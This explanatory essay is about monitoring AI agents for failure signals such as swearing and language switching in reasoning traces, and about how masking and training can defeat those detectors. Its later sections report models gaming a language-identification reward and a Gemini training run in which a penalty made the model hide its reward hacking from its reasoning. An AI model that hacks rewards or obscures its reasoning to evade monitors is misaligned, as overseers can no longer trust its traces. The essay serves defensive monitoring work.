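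Vals AI concludes that swearing doesn't predict failure. The model failed 96% of the 48 runs in which it swore, but it also failed about 75% of all graded runs, so about 36 of the 48 would probably have failed even if swearing had no connection with failure. It didn't swear in 96% of its failed runs, so an alarm triggered by swearing would have missed them.

The odds of failure were about 3 to 1 overall and 23 to 1 when the model swore. That difference is too large to be chance, but it may come from the length of the runs. The model never swore in a run of fewer than 100 steps, and it swore in 29 of the 370 runs with at least 500 steps. If long runs tend to involve harder tasks, an operator may learn little from the swearing that they couldn't learn by counting the steps.

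A follow-up, Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026), covered 200,353 runs by 102 models and found that only 14 of the models swore. They did so "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". Excluding Inkling 2 Small, models failed 29 of the 33 graded runs in which they used the strongest word, and never used it in a message.

TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that 12% of runs with swearing succeeded, compared with 39% of all runs. This comparison mixes models and tasks. About half of the swearing runs by Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, for example, came from ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its executable file and a description. A fairer test would compare runs by the same model on the same task, as with language switches.

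The normal rate of swearing varies greatly between models, from 8.2% of runs for MiMo V2.6 Pro to 0.5% for Kimi K3 and zero for 88 others. It can also change between versions. On Terminal-Bench 4, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs, while V2.5 Pro swore in none of 198. A single "wtf" is therefore much more unusual for some models than for others.

The study of Inkling 2 Small also shows why an alarm should count affected runs rather than individual words. Two runs that got stuck in loops account for 241 of the model's 316 uses of the strongest word. A simple word search would also have missed nearly all the swearing in another run, where the model wrote a censored version of the word 787 times and the full word only five times. Vals AI left censored spellings out of its count.

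### How masking hides a fault

Masking can hide the visible sign of a fault without fixing it. The Language Confusion Gate cut the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%. If a fault later tripled the underlying rate to 13.5% and the gate still removed the same proportion, readers would see stray characters in only 0.3% of translations.

The operator can keep the signal by recording each token the gate blocks. In the same example, these records would show the increase from 4.5% to 13.5% while users still received mostly clean answers. The records would need their own baseline, because the gate sometimes blocks a legitimate word.

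A foreign character that appears despite the mask deserves more attention than one from an unmasked model. The mask may not have covered that character, or the later step that picks the token may be faulty. A record of which tokens the mask allowed would help distinguish between these causes.

Other software can hide switches too. An application might automatically retry when an answer is in the wrong language, or show users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself, so the alarm should check the model's raw output.

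### How training can defeat a detector

A model can also learn to pass the detector while still switching languages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* when they reproduced M-Thinker, which trains models to reason in the user's language. M-Thinker rewards a model when a language identifier judges the response as a whole to be in that language, and uses a second model to reward reasoning that matches good reasoning in English.

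One of their examples is a mathematics question in Thai about which fractions have decimals that end. The trained model's reasoning mixes Thai with many English and Chinese words and reaches the correct answer, 202. The language identifier, langdetect, gave the response a 0.9999995 probability of being Thai.

That number means that the program judged Thai to be by far the best match for the response as a whole, not that 99.99995% of the text was Thai. The model could therefore earn the language reward with enough Thai text while also using English and Chinese, in which it reasons better. A script check would have found the Chinese characters immediately.

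The language reward alone does not explain the result. Wang, Liu and colleagues had mostly good results when they trained models with a similar reward for the whole response but without the second model's reward. Evasion seems to have become a problem when another reward favoured reasoning patterns that were stronger in English and Chinese. Their evidence comes from a reproduction of a competing method, so the original M-Thinker models may behave differently.

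Their own method uses a stricter check. It removes mathematical content, identifies the language of each line, and calculates the share of lines in the target language. During training, the share needed for a reward rises from 10% to 95%. The difference shows in the percentage of responses that were both correct and mostly in the target language:

| Training method | At least 80% of lines in the target language | At least 95% of lines |
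|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues' method | 37.9% | 34.3% |

The two methods look almost equal under the looser standard, so an alarm with a low threshold could miss the difference.

Checking each line leaves another loophole, because a model could put all its English reasoning into one very long line. Wang, Liu and colleagues checked for this and found that their model's longest lines were longer than other models' in most languages. However, langdetect assigned at least 96.7% of these lines to the target language, and DeepSeek-V3, used as a separate check, found mixed languages in only 0.7% to 1.6%. The DeepSeek-V3 result is better evidence because the model had trained against langdetect. But DeepSeek-V3 checked only the longest lines, so its result could not rule out single foreign words elsewhere.

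### When a penalty removes only the words

Google found a similar problem in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run whose model Google did not release. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

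Anyone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty reduced the mentions, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

The experiment did not involve language switches, so it is only indirect evidence about them. A language consistency reward can make a model write in one language, as it did with DeepSeek-R1. But if switches were a symptom of some other fault, training the model to avoid them could remove the symptom without fixing the fault.

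Some models may also be able to control their reasoning traces when asked. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all other current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. A trace that stays in one language is weaker evidence of normal behaviour if the model can easily control its trace.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one detector out of training. Washbourne and colleagues did this with ZAYA1-8B's rare-token measure, which they monitored but did not use to change rewards. They used the repetition check for both monitoring and rewards, giving no reward to a response that failed it, even if the final answer was correct. This discourages repetitive text, but it also makes a low failure count weaker evidence that training is going well.

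A developer could use a language identifier in training and monitor for language switches by counting characters from each script. The monitoring results should not decide which training responses earn a reward or which model version the developer keeps, because repeated selection can also favour models that happen to escape the detector. Bilingual reviewers should read a random sample of the responses that passed both checks to look for switches that both detectors missed.
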